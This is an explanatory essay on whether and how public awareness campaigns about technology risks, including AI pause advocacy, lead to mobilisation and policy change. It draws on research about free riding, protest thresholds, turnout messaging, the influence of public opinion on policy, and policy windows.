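# How public awareness campaigns about technology risks become collective action or policy change

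## What does it take for awareness of a risk to change anything?

An awareness campaign is an organised effort to inform the public about a risk, whether or not it also asks people to act. Such campaigns have accompanied many of the frightening technologies of the past eighty years, including nuclear weapons, nuclear power, the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, gene splicing and genetically modified crops. A ban or treaty followed some campaigns, but little changed after others. The people raising the alarm were often technologists, meaning those who research or build a technology or lead the companies that do.

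AI is an unusual case because company heads and their own safety staff have publicly warned that it could end in catastrophe. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that these warnings reached a mass audience in September 2026. Activists now build campaigns around such statements. ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), collects them on its web page *AI Industry Leaders*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page recruiting for a walkout on 20 October 2026, quotes near the top the chief executives of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, along with safety researchers at those companies. A freeze, or pause, means a halt to training more capable AI systems until stated conditions are met.

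### The hope as an argument

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put the hope about as strongly as anyone has. They work for PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, and they write that if everyone believed what the leaders of AI companies believe, AI research would stop tomorrow. Written out, the argument has four premises:

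1. Most people do not know what technologists say about AI.
2. They would object if they did.
3. Enough of those who object would act.
4. Their action would change what governments or companies do.

If all four premises hold, telling people about a risk is enough. But each premise matters only if the ones above it hold, so doubts compound. If each has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all four have about a 24% chance (0.7 to the fourth power). Nobody knows the real figures, and a premise can be partly true, but the calculation shows how a plan can sound reasonable at every step and still usually fail.

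Campaigners disagree about what is holding back action on AI risk. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 blog post, argues that ordinary people mostly think of AI as chatbots, and that informing them would put real pressure on the US government. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that most people already want AI slowed down, and that the obstacles are the race between companies and countries, a lack of urgency, and the difficulty of taking in how bad things could get. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 post, argues that policymakers leave known safeguards unused because few of them believe the problem exists. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because someone can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without having heard what its makers expect.

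Of the four assumptions, the safest seems to be that people would object once they heard about the risk. Axios noted that people inside a lab can use a 10% chance of catastrophe as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug. Climate research gives a reason for caution, though. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and 72% guessed below the correct figure of about 97%. Some participants then read the correct figure, and a control group did not.

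The message corrected many of the wrong guesses. Perceptions of the consensus rose by 0.47 standard deviations, which puts the typical reader above roughly 68% of the control group. Worry rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which puts the typical reader above about 52%, where 50% would mean no effect. The message did not directly increase support for public action. A second version added that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis, and it did no better. These were online convenience samples, and two thirds of the participants had degrees. The messages also worked better on people who had not seen them before, so messages about a newer risk than climate change may have larger effects.

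People can also object to a risk without acting on it. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, believes it, files it under "interesting, probably true", and goes back to the issues that voters write to her about. They base the scene on a PauseAI conference in Brussels where, by their account, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support. They conclude that organised voters are what is missing. They may be right, but a politician who did not intend to act might well say the same thing, and Da Rui and Fournes were writing to raise money for organising voters.

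Awareness can also lead to action that changes no policy. By early 2026, 112 British lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on superintelligence, according to the campaign's originator in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. A reader replied that signing a vague statement is a "fake" action compared with passing a law that stops companies making money, and the originator conceded that there were statements but no such laws. PauseAI's explanation is that politicians who understand the risk might still not want their own country to slow down, because it would give up economic and strategic gains. Da Rui and Fournes therefore think a pause needs more than public demand. Elites would also have to agree that pausing is the responsible course, several major powers would have to want it, a technical and governance framework would have to be ready, and somebody would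 have to be in a position to use a sudden opportunity.

### Between hearing and acting

Awareness means only that someone has heard of a risk, or of what experts say about it. A person can be aware of a warning and think it silly. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about or vote on, as distinct from what they think of it. Concern can be high where salience is close to nil, because telling a pollster that something is worrying takes little effort. One sceptical reader of the ControlAI post in effect asked about salience, questioning whether any member of the House of Commons had AI takeover among their top five issues, and guessed that none did.

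Mobilisation is the process by which people who agree with a cause come to act on it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, described a "mobilization gap" in which polls found majorities worried about AI but few people took part in any campaign. The group said almost nobody had researched how to turn that worry into participation. Part of the gap is due to the collective action problem, in which each person benefits from a shared result whether or not they help, so too few help.

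A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as jobs, children or extinction. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to things they already believe. Irreplaceable mixes its frames, with careers, backyards, privacy and the climate appearing below quotations about human extinction.

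*Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 analysis from Social Change Lab published in Waging Nonviolence, lists five ingredients of a movement: shared grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources such as money and networks, and political opportunity. Telling people about a risk supplies part of the grievance and little else on that list. Trigger events, also called focusing events, are sudden, visible incidents that push an issue onto the political agenda. Social Change Lab includes a standard example, the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, but cautions that such events mostly amplify movements that already exist. Political opportunity is how open a political system is to challengers through its courts, parties, elections and official reviews.

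### Do people only lack the facts?

The information deficit model holds that people fail to act because they lack facts. *Facts versus feelings isn't the way to think about communicating science*, in The Conversation, summarizes it as the belief that people will eventually come around if you throw more facts at them. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, called it the most widely held model of what audiences need. They also said it was wrong, in *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (December 2016), which makes both points. The full report is *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017).

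Communication researchers doubt the model partly because people interpret facts through their values and their trust in the source, so the same information can lead two people to different conclusions. Behaviour also often stays the same even when people absorb the facts. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier studies) of attempts to change what people do. Among efforts aimed at individuals, those that add knowledge ranked last. Education shifted climate-friendly behaviour by 0.09 standard deviations. Information about vaccines multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.04, and correcting misinformation multiplied them by 0.94, so neither helped. Building habits and social support worked better, and making the behaviour easier to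 carry out worked best. *Scientific Impact on Socially Beneficial Behaviors* (Albarracin, 2025) gives the same ordering, but it uses the same efficacy figures and so doesn't independently confirm the result.

In the 2024 review, people who know more about money handle it better, with a correlation of 0.29. The correlation falls to 0.09 when researchers measure knowledge first and behaviour afterwards, so part of the link probably comes from people learning about money by handling it. Similarly, if AI protesters are well informed about AI, some of them probably learned about it after they joined the protests.

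Most of this evidence concerns private behaviour such as recycling, condom use and visits to the dentist. The numbers do not apply directly to writing to a lawmaker, which is easier than changing a diet and has a much less personal reward.

Some researchers also think the field has gone too far in rejecting the model. In a 2026 commentary, *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo point out that the evidence shows only that textbook science knowledge, such as knowing that the Earth goes around the Sun, is weakly related to favourable attitudes to science. They see much better evidence for messages about risks and benefits, what other people do, what the audience can do, and whom to trust. The effects they claim are on beliefs and feelings, which often go along with behaviour. Albarracín and colleagues looked at behaviour itself, so the two positions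 conflict less than they first appear to.

A technologist's warning about AI tells people about a risk, so it has a better chance of changing something than a physics lesson does. It is less clear whether audiences trust it. An engineer who calls their own product dangerous seems to be speaking against their interest, but *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* suggests that AI companies may be overselling how close they are to transformative systems to attract investment, and many listeners may hear the warnings as advertising. A quoted warning on its own also leaves out what other people are doing about the risk and what one more person could do.

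### Whether the campaign did it

Crediting a campaign with a government's action requires showing that the campaign came first, accounting for other possible causes, and fairly estimating what would probably have happened without the campaign.

Accounts of campaigns can get even the order of events wrong. Waging Nonviolence published the claim that activists forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom such a system had misidentified. But San Francisco's supervisors voted for their ban in May 2019, and police arrested Williams in January 2020. His case cannot have caused that ban, though it may have helped campaigns elsewhere.

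Showing that a campaign came before a policy change is also not enough to show that it caused the change. Irreplaceable says that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The only support this gives for a causal link is the order of events. More than five years passed between the rally and the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and in that time Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union, which is a strong rival explanation. The campaign may still have been one of several causes the treaty needed, or have brought it forward or changed its terms, but the order of events alone does not show that it did.

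The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the campaign. The climate researchers could observe this because their control group never saw the message, but the 1982 rally has no control group. Historians and political scientists instead look at a similar country that had no campaign, the trend before the campaign began, or records of what officials told one another while they were deciding. All of these can mislead. For example, a country may have developed a large campaign because its politics were already shifting, in which case comparing it with a quieter neighbour overstates the campaign's effect.

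The originator of ControlAI's campaign admits in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that it was hard to know how much the group's early campaigns, on an AI summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, had contributed to anything. The originator is far surer about the later campaign, and credits it with two House of Lords debates in January 2026. A sceptical commenter tried to estimate what would have happened without it. By their count, only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and a different motion on AI from the same winter had 33 signatures. Perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign something critical of AI whoever asks them. The commenter added that the Lords debate five to ten issues every working day. Another commenter, who runs similar awareness work in France, found the 112 names impressive. The sceptic's comparison is crude, but a count of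 signatures alone doesn't show how many MPs would have signed something similar without the campaign.

### Four different kinds of success

When people say a campaign worked, they may mean that it changed minds, built an organised movement, won a law, or changed how or whether a technology was built. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Surveys and experiments can detect changed minds. A movement consists of people who keep turning up, and an unpopular view can have one when a popular view does not. A law needs a legislative majority to pass and willing officials to enforce it, so a signed pledge or a debate is far from enough.

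Protest can change what companies do with a technology without any new law. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use AI in drone warfare, after its own employees protested. The pressure came from a few thousand employees the company needed, while the wider public mostly looked on. The protest got Google out of the project but did not keep AI out of drone warfare, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

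## Why do most people who agree with a campaign never take part?

Agreeing with a campaign is only the first step towards acting for it, and campaigns lose people at every later step. In a 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement and its mass demonstration of 1983, Klandermans and Oegema, two researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, found four reasons people stayed away. Some had no sympathy for the movement, some sympathised but nobody tried to recruit them, some heard the appeal but did not feel moved to go, and the rest wanted to go but could still be prevented by something such as work or illness.

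Klandermans and Oegema argue that these losses need different explanations and different work from organisers. Telling the public about a risk mostly adds sympathisers. Doubling the number of sympathisers would at best double turnout, and would probably raise it by less, because new sympathisers are likely to be less keen than existing ones.

How organisers ask makes a large difference. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) cites an older experiment on getting people to vote. Among people who would otherwise have stayed at home, a mailing brought out about 1% and a visit to the door brought out 15.6%. Voting is more familiar and less risky than protesting, so the figures may not transfer, but visits could lose much of that advantage and still work better than mailings. Organisers can also reach people through groups they already belong to. Gerhards and Rucht,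 in *Mesomobilization Contexts*, describe two protest campaigns in West Germany in which broad shared frames connected many groups with different concerns, each of which presumably had members it could ask.

Many people who plan to join a protest don't go. Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students in Hong Kong a week before the city's yearly democracy march in 2016. About 17% said they would go or probably would, and 3% went. On the morning of the march, a bookseller who was due to lead it pulled out, fearing for his safety, which may explain some of the gap.

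### The free rider's arithmetic

People who want a campaign to win and have heard its appeal may still not feel moved to join. The classic explanation is the collective action problem, in which supporters can leave the work to one another. The economist Mancur Olson set it out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose 10,000 people live near the site of a planned chemical plant, and stopping it is worth £100 to each of them. Going to a rally costs a resident £10 in time and fares, and each extra person there raises the chance of stopping the plant by one in 10,000. A resident who goes therefore spends £10 for an expected personal benefit of one penny (£100 ÷ 10,000).

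If all 10,000 go, the plant is certain to be stopped and each person ends up £90 better off. But any one of them could stay at home, save the £10, and still have a 99.99% chance of the £100 benefit. If everyone reasons this way, nobody goes and the plant gets built. Making the action easier doesn't solve the problem by itself. An online petition that takes ten pence worth of someone's time still costs them ten times the penny they can expect to gain by signing.

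Groups have several ways round this. One is to be small. If only five households live near the site and each one's effort raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, a household gains £20 on average for its £10. Another is to offer what Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that only participants get, such as a trade union's legal help for its members or the company of friends on a march. Groups can also compel people to contribute, as some unions do by making everyone in a workplace pay dues.

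People who care about others also have more reason to take part. One person at the rally adds only a penny to their own expected benefit but about £100 to everyone's combined. A resident who valued a stranger's gain at a tenth of their own would therefore roughly break even. Cantoni and colleagues found some support for this in Hong Kong, where students who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march, even among students with similar politics. A campaign against a catastrophe that would hit everybody has a very large total benefit at stake, so even a little altruism should add a lot to the reason to join. But altruism only helps if people believe that their own presence changes the odds at all.

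### What sets those who act apart

Psychologists have mostly doubted that people weigh costs and benefits this way. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts Olson's individual, who carefully calculates them, with the newer idea that people act because they think and feel as members of a group. People who see themselves this way may reasonably ask what "we" can achieve, even if each could achieve almost nothing alone.

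The best summary of the evidence from that period is *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, a meta-analysis by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008). It pooled 182 results on how three motives relate to protest, which ranged from signing a petition to joining a demonstration. The motives are a sense of injustice (thinking that one's group is treated unfairly, or feeling angry about it), efficacy (believing that the group can solve its problem by acting together) and identity (how strongly people feel that they belong to the group).

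All three motives correlated with protest to about the same degree: 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Psychologists consider these medium-sized effects. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the differences between people in protest. Each motive still had an effect after van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for the other two.

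The averages combine studies that measured only whether people approved of protest with studies that measured whether they intended to join or had joined. Combining them obscures a drop that matters for campaigners.

| Motive | Approving of protest | Intending to take part | Taking part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injustice | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Efficacy | 0.70 (two samples only) | 0.36 | 0.25 |
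| Identity | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Motives were weaker predictors in studies that came closer to measuring what people did. A sense of injustice explained about 20% of the differences in approval but about 4% of the differences in action. The size of this drop is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for whether a study was an experiment. The measure of action also includes people's own reports of what they had done in the past. Identity's predictive power weakened least, which is a point in favour of organisations that give supporters something to belong to.

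Feelings predicted protest better than judgements did. Anger and resentment about a group's treatment correlated at 0.49 with collective action, against 0.34 for perceiving the treatment as unfair. Identifying with a movement also predicted collective action better (0.43) than identifying with the disadvantaged group it represents (0.34). Telling people a technologist's estimate of the chance of disaster seems more likely to produce a judgement than anger. They may come to think that a technology is dangerous without feeling that anyone has wronged them.

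Van Zomeren and colleagues also separated lasting disadvantages, such as those of an ethnic minority, from ones tied to a particular issue or event, such as plans for a wind farm next to a neighbourhood. Injustice and efficacy predicted action much better for disadvantages tied to an issue or event (0.41 and 0.39) than for lasting ones (0.28 and 0.25), while identity predicted it equally well for both. Local fights over a plant or a power station therefore seem easier to organise than action against lasting disadvantage.

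Protesting may itself produce some of the anger and attachment to the group. But Van Zomeren and colleagues found no significant difference in effect size between studies that could separate cause from effect and studies that could not, so these motives probably do cause some of the action. A harder problem is that all these studies concern groups with a grievance of their own, while a technology that might harm everybody does not single out such a group. Opponents of the technology would have to build a shared identity around that opposition.

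### Waiting for others to start

People also consider how many others are taking part. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on this factor alone in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. For example, a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a big crowd. Some people have a threshold of zero and will start alone, and others would never join.

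Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Replacing the person with threshold 1 with a second person with threshold 2 ends the riot at one rioter, because nobody else will join after the first window breaks. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

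In the general version, r is the share of the crowd that has joined so far, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. At the next moment, the share that has joined is F(r), so the riot keeps growing until F(r) = r.

Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the thresholds have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of 12.2, the riot stalls at about 6 people. At 12.3, nearly everyone joins. Average willingness is the same in both crowds, so a poll that measured only the average would not reveal the difference.

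If real campaigns work like this, a failed campaign may have had almost the same supporters as one that drew large crowds, and after-the-fact explanations based on public mood are suspect. Small changes in who is there probably matter less in real crowds, however. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes. In the second square, for example, anybody who threw a stone on a whim would fill the gap, and the riot would continue. The model also takes people's thresholds as given, so it doesn't explain how a campaign might lower them.

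### When "everyone is joining" keeps people at home

Organisers tend to assume that a big expected turnout draws more people in, and threshold models tend to be built on the same assumption. The Hong Kong researchers tested it. A week before the march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and had them guess what share of the other students surveyed planned to go. They paid students for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked everyone whether they had gone. All three surveys were answered by 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong.

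The effect of hearing the true figure depended on what students had guessed. Most had guessed too low. Hearing the figure raised their estimate of how many would turn up by about 4.5 percentage points and made them 2.1 points less likely to go themselves. Those who had guessed too high cut their estimates by about 9.5 points and became 6.4 points more likely to go. The two effects cancelled out, so the message changed average turnout very little.

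Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so these percentages are based on small numbers. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who heard the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who heard it marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not, and that difference is only weakly significant. The evidence that a discouraging number raises turnout is therefore stronger than the evidence that an encouraging one lowers it. Attendance was self-reported, although the researchers checked that these students would answer most sensitive political questions honestly.

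Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the pattern. The first is Olson's, that a student who expects a good crowd may think the march will do fine without them. Second, students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a bigger march. Third, going to a small march is a stronger sign of a person's convictions, which may matter to someone with radical friends. They found hints of all three in their data but could not settle which mattered most.

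They expect the pattern in long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest. In a single uprising that will either topple a ruler or fail, a larger turnout should draw more people in, as in Granovetter's square. They note that the effect might reverse even at the same march if turnout were different. A technology campaign in a democracy is also long-running, but its supporters have little reason to fear a crackdown.

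The message "thousands are coming" is therefore riskier than it looks. It may encourage someone who thinks the cause is hopeless, but someone who already agrees may take it as a reason to stay at home. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people learn, during a German national election, that thousands have marched. This raised their opinion of how effective the movement was, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions stayed the same. The correlations above suggest that this higher opinion should help recruitment, but the Hong Kong students show how it could also backfire.

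Knowing that a friend is going probably draws people to a protest more than knowing how many others will be there. Cantoni and colleagues cite research on student protests in Chile which found that having peers take part made students more likely to join. That research can't isolate the effect of expected turnout, because peers also tell each other when and where to go, which is useful to organisers.

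### What people say would move them

Campaigners often choose their wording by asking people what they would respond to. A trial with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, shows how badly this can go. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) showed adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford in the week before a local Extinction Rebellion talk. Each user saw one randomly chosen version. The text was either a polite request or an exhortation that included the line "don't stand by idly". The picture showed a protest, a flood or a diverse group of people. The researchers counted how many users clicked the link about the talk.

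The exhortation beat the polite request, and did best alongside the flood. The London School of Economics summary *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that focus groups had preferred the polite version before the trial. People evidently don't always respond to the adverts they like, and those in a focus group may judge an advert by whether it seems considerate. Part of the mismatch may also be because the people in those groups differed from Facebook users in general.

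Few people clicked on even the winning advert. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, a blog post about the trial, gives its click rate as 2% in the best city and around 1.5% in the other two. Even if all 350,000 users had seen that advert and clicked at the best city's rate, it would have drawn only 7,000 clicks. The researchers could not measure how many of those who clicked came to a talk, and Glessmer points out that some may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm a low opinion of the movement. If the drop from planning to going was similar to the one in Hong Kong, the advert would have brought very few people to the talks.

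The polite request attracted fewer clicks than the exhortation, but the trial doesn't show that asking nicely "backfires", as Shreedhar says in LSE's summary. Everyone in the trial saw an advert, so the polite request may still have attracted more clicks than no advert would have. Shreedhar's (2026) explanation, in an interview in *Tell, don't ask*, is that the tone has to fit the situation, so people discount a gentle invitation to deal with an emergency. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately.

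Urgent messages may not work best everywhere, either. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that an online test of 17 kinds of climate message on 31,324 Americans favoured positive ones. The participants had signed up for a survey and were doing short exercises, such as writing about why protecting the environment is patriotic. Facebook users were scrolling past, and an alarming picture may be better at getting them to stop.

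Of the three British cities, Birmingham responded most and Cardiff least, even though Cardiff faces the higher flood risk. Shreedhar interprets this to mean that a risk does not motivate people unless they know about it and connect it with climate change. She adds that existing concern and the visibility of local activists may also matter, but three cities are too few to separate these explanations.

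## When do public opinion and protest change policy?

A campaign that wins public support and gets people to march still needs lawmakers to respond before policy changes. Political scientists have measured how closely US policy follows opinion polls, and they disagree sharply about the results.

### Whose opinion policy follows

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 questions that pollsters asked national samples between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed change in US policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated support among Americans in the middle of the income scale, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th percentile, to represent the affluent. They also counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups were for and against each change.

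Tested separately, the views of average citizens, the affluent and the lobbies each predicted what the government did. But the groups often want the same things, so Gilens and Page put all three into one regression. In effect, this compares policies that had the same support from the affluent and the lobbies but different support from average citizens. A figure of zero below means a group's support made no difference to whether a change happened.

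| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered with the other two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that a policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about a 45% chance when four in five did. Support among average citizens barely affected the chance, and they concluded that these citizens have "little or no independent influence". If they are right, a campaign could convince every average citizen that a technology is dangerous and still not change policy unless it also convinced affluent people or lobbies.

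Middle-income and affluent people usually agree on policy, though. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same policies and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6%. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answers this kind of objection by separating influence from getting what one wants. People may get the policies they want only because the affluent want them too. This matters to campaigners because if the public changed its mind and the affluent did not, the public would find that it had no influence. Gilens had pointed out that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied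 that this made little practical difference. By Enns's count, closing the gap would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the policies.

The statistics are also in dispute. Bashir (2015) simulated a world in which average citizens had substantial influence and reported that Gilens and Page's method would miss that influence more than 20% of the time. But the simulation was flawed, because it kept only the roughly 5% of simulated datasets that resembled the real one in certain ways, and those had unusually weak links between average citizens and policy. It also included a step that shrank the influence he had built in. Without the filter and that step, the method misses the influence less than 1% of the time. Bashir's stronger point is that the full regression explains only about 7% of the variation in what the government did, so whatever mostly decides policy is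 not among its variables.

A newer criticism concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at policies where support among two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. That seems a sensible way to see who wins. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that it can hide influence that exists. Take four invented policies:

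- The affluent like two of them more than the poor do. Support among the poor is 20% and 40%, and the chances of adoption are 37% and 43%.
- The poor like the other two more than the affluent do. Support among the poor is 60% and 80%, and the chances of adoption are 34% and 40%.

Within each pair, a policy with 20 points more support among the poor is 6 points more likely to be adopted. But a straight line fitted through all four is exactly flat, because the policies the poor like best are in the pair that passes less often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

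Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data. The figure for people at the tenth income percentile was 0.02 when he lumped the policies together and 0.33 once he allowed for the two kinds having different average chances of adoption. The figure for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. But when he simulated data in which policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still showed influence for the poor, because the two groups' preferences are so alike. He therefore concludes that these data cannot show which income group policy follows. For the public as a whole, the data do show that policy followed public support at least as closely as it followed the positions of business lobbies.

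In a 2026 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the overall conclusion, since policies that the affluent like more than other people do are still likelier to pass. Enns replied that most affluent people oppose some of these policies. For example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a 1986 proposal to cut Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. He also noted that the 90th income percentile is well short of rich. In 2022 it was a family income of about $155,000, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Nobody in this dispute has measured the influence of billionaires, which matters a good deal when the issue is a technology that some of them own.

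Both sides' figures show that popular changes often fail. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time, and that the rate for the affluent was only slightly higher, at 52%. In the 185 disputes that Branham and colleagues examined, the government left things as they were 125 times. This inertia hinders campaigns for new restrictions on a technology, which need the government to act, but helps campaigns to block a subsidy or permit.

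### Issues that few people follow

Gilens and Page's data give a question about abortion the same weight as one about the president's line-item veto, even though voters don't weigh the two equally and can only punish politicians for decisions they notice.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has more influence over policy when the public pays little attention. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters follow such rules. Managers usually got the ones they wanted whichever party governed, because lawmakers relied on their expertise, journalists tended to accept their account, and no politician could win votes by opposing them. Culpepper called this quiet politics. Managers found it much harder to keep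 politicians from intervening on executive pay, which angers the public and gets a lot of press.

If Culpepper is right, a campaign can help by making an issue prominent even if it changes nobody's mind, because politicians then have to think about how voters will react. A poll on how AI ranks among the issues people vote on would also be a better guide to the prospects for a law than a poll on how worried people are about AI.

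Public attention may influence policy less than it seems to. Issues often gain attention because of a scandal, which also weakens the companies involved in other ways, so some of the effect credited to attention may come from the scandal itself. Attention also rarely lasts as long as policymaking does. After a law passes, officials spend years writing detailed rules about things like testing standards, and the companies stay involved after most voters have stopped paying attention.

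### How long the chance lasts

*Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first the problem worries few people besides experts. Then some event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. After a while people learn what the solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged, others get bored, and attention moves to a newer issue. Interest in the old one lingers and occasionally revives.

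Downs thought public concern faded mainly for problems that harm a minority and are not exciting enough to hold an audience. He expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most, because pollution is visible and threatens nearly everyone. A predicted catastrophe would also threaten everyone, but there is nothing to see until it happens, so by his reasoning concern about it could fade quickly or slowly.

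His cycle leaves room for lasting change, because institutions founded while the public is alarmed can outlast the alarm. The first Earth Day, a day of environmental demonstrations across the United States, took place in April 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. The agency has regulated ever since, including through long periods when voters were focused on other issues. A campaign may gain more from getting an agency or a reporting requirement set up at the peak of public alarm than from keeping the public alarmed for another year.

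John Kingdon explained why some peaks produce laws and others don't. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he and his colleagues carried out 247 interviews, spread over four years, with people working in and around the US government on health and transport. He came to see policymaking as three processes that run mostly independently:

- Officials come to regard some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a bad statistic.
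- Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years, and discard those that look unworkable or too expensive.
- Politics shifts, through elections, changes in the national mood or pressure from organised groups.

A law becomes likely when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, since officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or the people who cared about it may leave office. Someone therefore needs to have a proposal ready and be close enough to power to attach it to the current problem. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI made a similar point when they asked for a worked-out framework and people in a position to use a sudden opportunity.

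Kingdon had expected the news media to have a large influence on what officials worked on, but he found in his interviews that they mostly reported what officials were already doing, which is less encouraging for awareness campaigns. His theory is also hard to test, because it is much easier to identify an open policy window after a law has passed than in advance.

### Rain on the Tea Party

The effects of protests, like those of campaigns, are hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where opinion is already moving. A county with a big rally against government spending probably has many residents who would have voted Republican anyway. Researchers cannot hold rallies in randomly chosen places, but the weather can change rally attendance in a nearly random way.

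The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, became prominent through rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing income tax returns. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were about as likely to get rain but stayed dry. They also allowed for differences in population and in how the counties voted in 2008.

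Rain keeps some people home from a rally, but rain on one day in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November of the following year. So if wet and dry counties that were alike beforehand vote differently, the size of the rally is the likely reason.

Rain roughly halved attendance. In a county of 100,000 people, that meant about 80 fewer protesters in 2009 and about 1,000 fewer Republican votes in the 2010 U.S. House elections. Using several methods, the researchers estimated that each additional protester brought seven to fourteen more Republican votes.

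Eighty protesters could not have cast a thousand votes themselves, so the rallies must have had some other effect. Madestam and colleagues found that places with good weather for the rallies later had a stronger movement and more support for its positions. They conclude that the protests changed people's political views rather than just revealing existing ones. Members of Congress also responded to large protests in their districts by voting more conservatively.

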